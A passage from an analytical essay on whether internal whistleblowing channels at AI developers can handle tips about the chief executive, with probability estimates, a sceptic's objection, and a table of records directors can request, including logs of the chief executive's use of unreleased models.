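| Middle scenario | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Shares deter staff and no clear rule exists | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 7% |
| Staff feel secure, outsiders are watching and logs exist | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 24% |

Which version fits better depends mainly on the accusation. An AI developer may do somewhat better than an ordinary company when the tip alleges false expenses, harassment or a lie to investors, where the rules are clear. It will probably do worse when the tip alleges a kind of model misuse that no policy mentions.

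### Whether fraud data apply at all

A sceptic could reject the whole estimate as falsely precise because it multiplies numbers from other settings. Most of the fraud cases behind those numbers involve stolen assets, often at small organisations, and the reporting surveys cover everything from rude emails to bribery. None covers a chief executive who controls a powerful new technology. The leading AI developers are also few, with unusual boards and very rich staff, and California's reporting law is less than a year old.

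The sceptic is right that the data don't show 12% to be a more accurate estimate than 6% or 25%, so 12% is too uncertain to quote as a forecast.

The data are still of some use, because the main obstacle is the accused person's power over the people who handle the tip, and that power doesn't depend on what the accused did. In American companies and Australian organisations, people who report senior managers face retaliation more often, across many kinds of misconduct. AI developers are probably no exception. Someone who refuses to estimate the four chances still has to decide whether to rely on the channel, and that decision involves an implicit guess about them.

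The arithmetic also supports one conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact inputs. For a single witness to have an even chance of success, the four chances must average about 84%, since 0.84^4 is roughly 0.5. If the chance of reporting is 59%, as for senior managers in the US survey, the other three must average about 95%. **A sceptic who thinks AI developers are different would have to believe that they are extraordinarily good at handling tips about their own chief executives before relying on an internal channel alone.**

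### What a director should ask to see

A director can replace many of the assumptions with evidence that outsiders lack:

| Input | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Number of tips | Every report in the past five years that named the chief executive or another officer, including concerns that staff raised in meetings |
| Reported | An anonymous survey by an outside firm, asking who has seen misconduct by an officer, whom they told, and why others kept quiet |
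| Reaches someone independent | A list of everyone who can open a report about the chief executive, and a record of who opened each one and when |
| Investigated | For each such report that nobody investigated, the reason, and the name and manager of the person who decided |
| Upheld | The files of rejected reports and of those closed for insufficient information, for an outside lawyer to reread |

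For the third row, the Journal of Accountancy suggests asking whether complaints of any kind about senior management go automatically to the audit committee, without anyone in management filtering them first. A director should ask to see this routing in the software's settings as well as in the policy.

The first row will contain perhaps two or three reports about the chief executive over five years, so the director should include reports about every officer. The director should also check what happened to each reporter's pay, share awards and job in the year after the report.

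For the second row, AIWI has designed a survey of AI insiders about barriers to speaking up, the channels they use and how companies evaluate their concerns. Directors could eventually compare their own survey with its results. The AIWI survey is voluntary and respondents don't have to name their employer, so a company's own survey would be more useful if staff trust the firm that runs it.

At an AI developer, the director should also ask whether the company logs the chief executive's own use of its models, including unreleased ones, how long it keeps the logs, and who can change or delete them. The director should ask for the written rule limiting what the chief executive may do with those models. If no such rule exists, the board can write one before anyone needs to enforce it.

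The board can use the test reports suggested earlier to estimate the chance that a tip reaches someone independent. If five invented reports about the chief executive all reach a director, the board can be 95% confident that the true chance is at least 55%. If ten out of ten do, that minimum rises to 74%.
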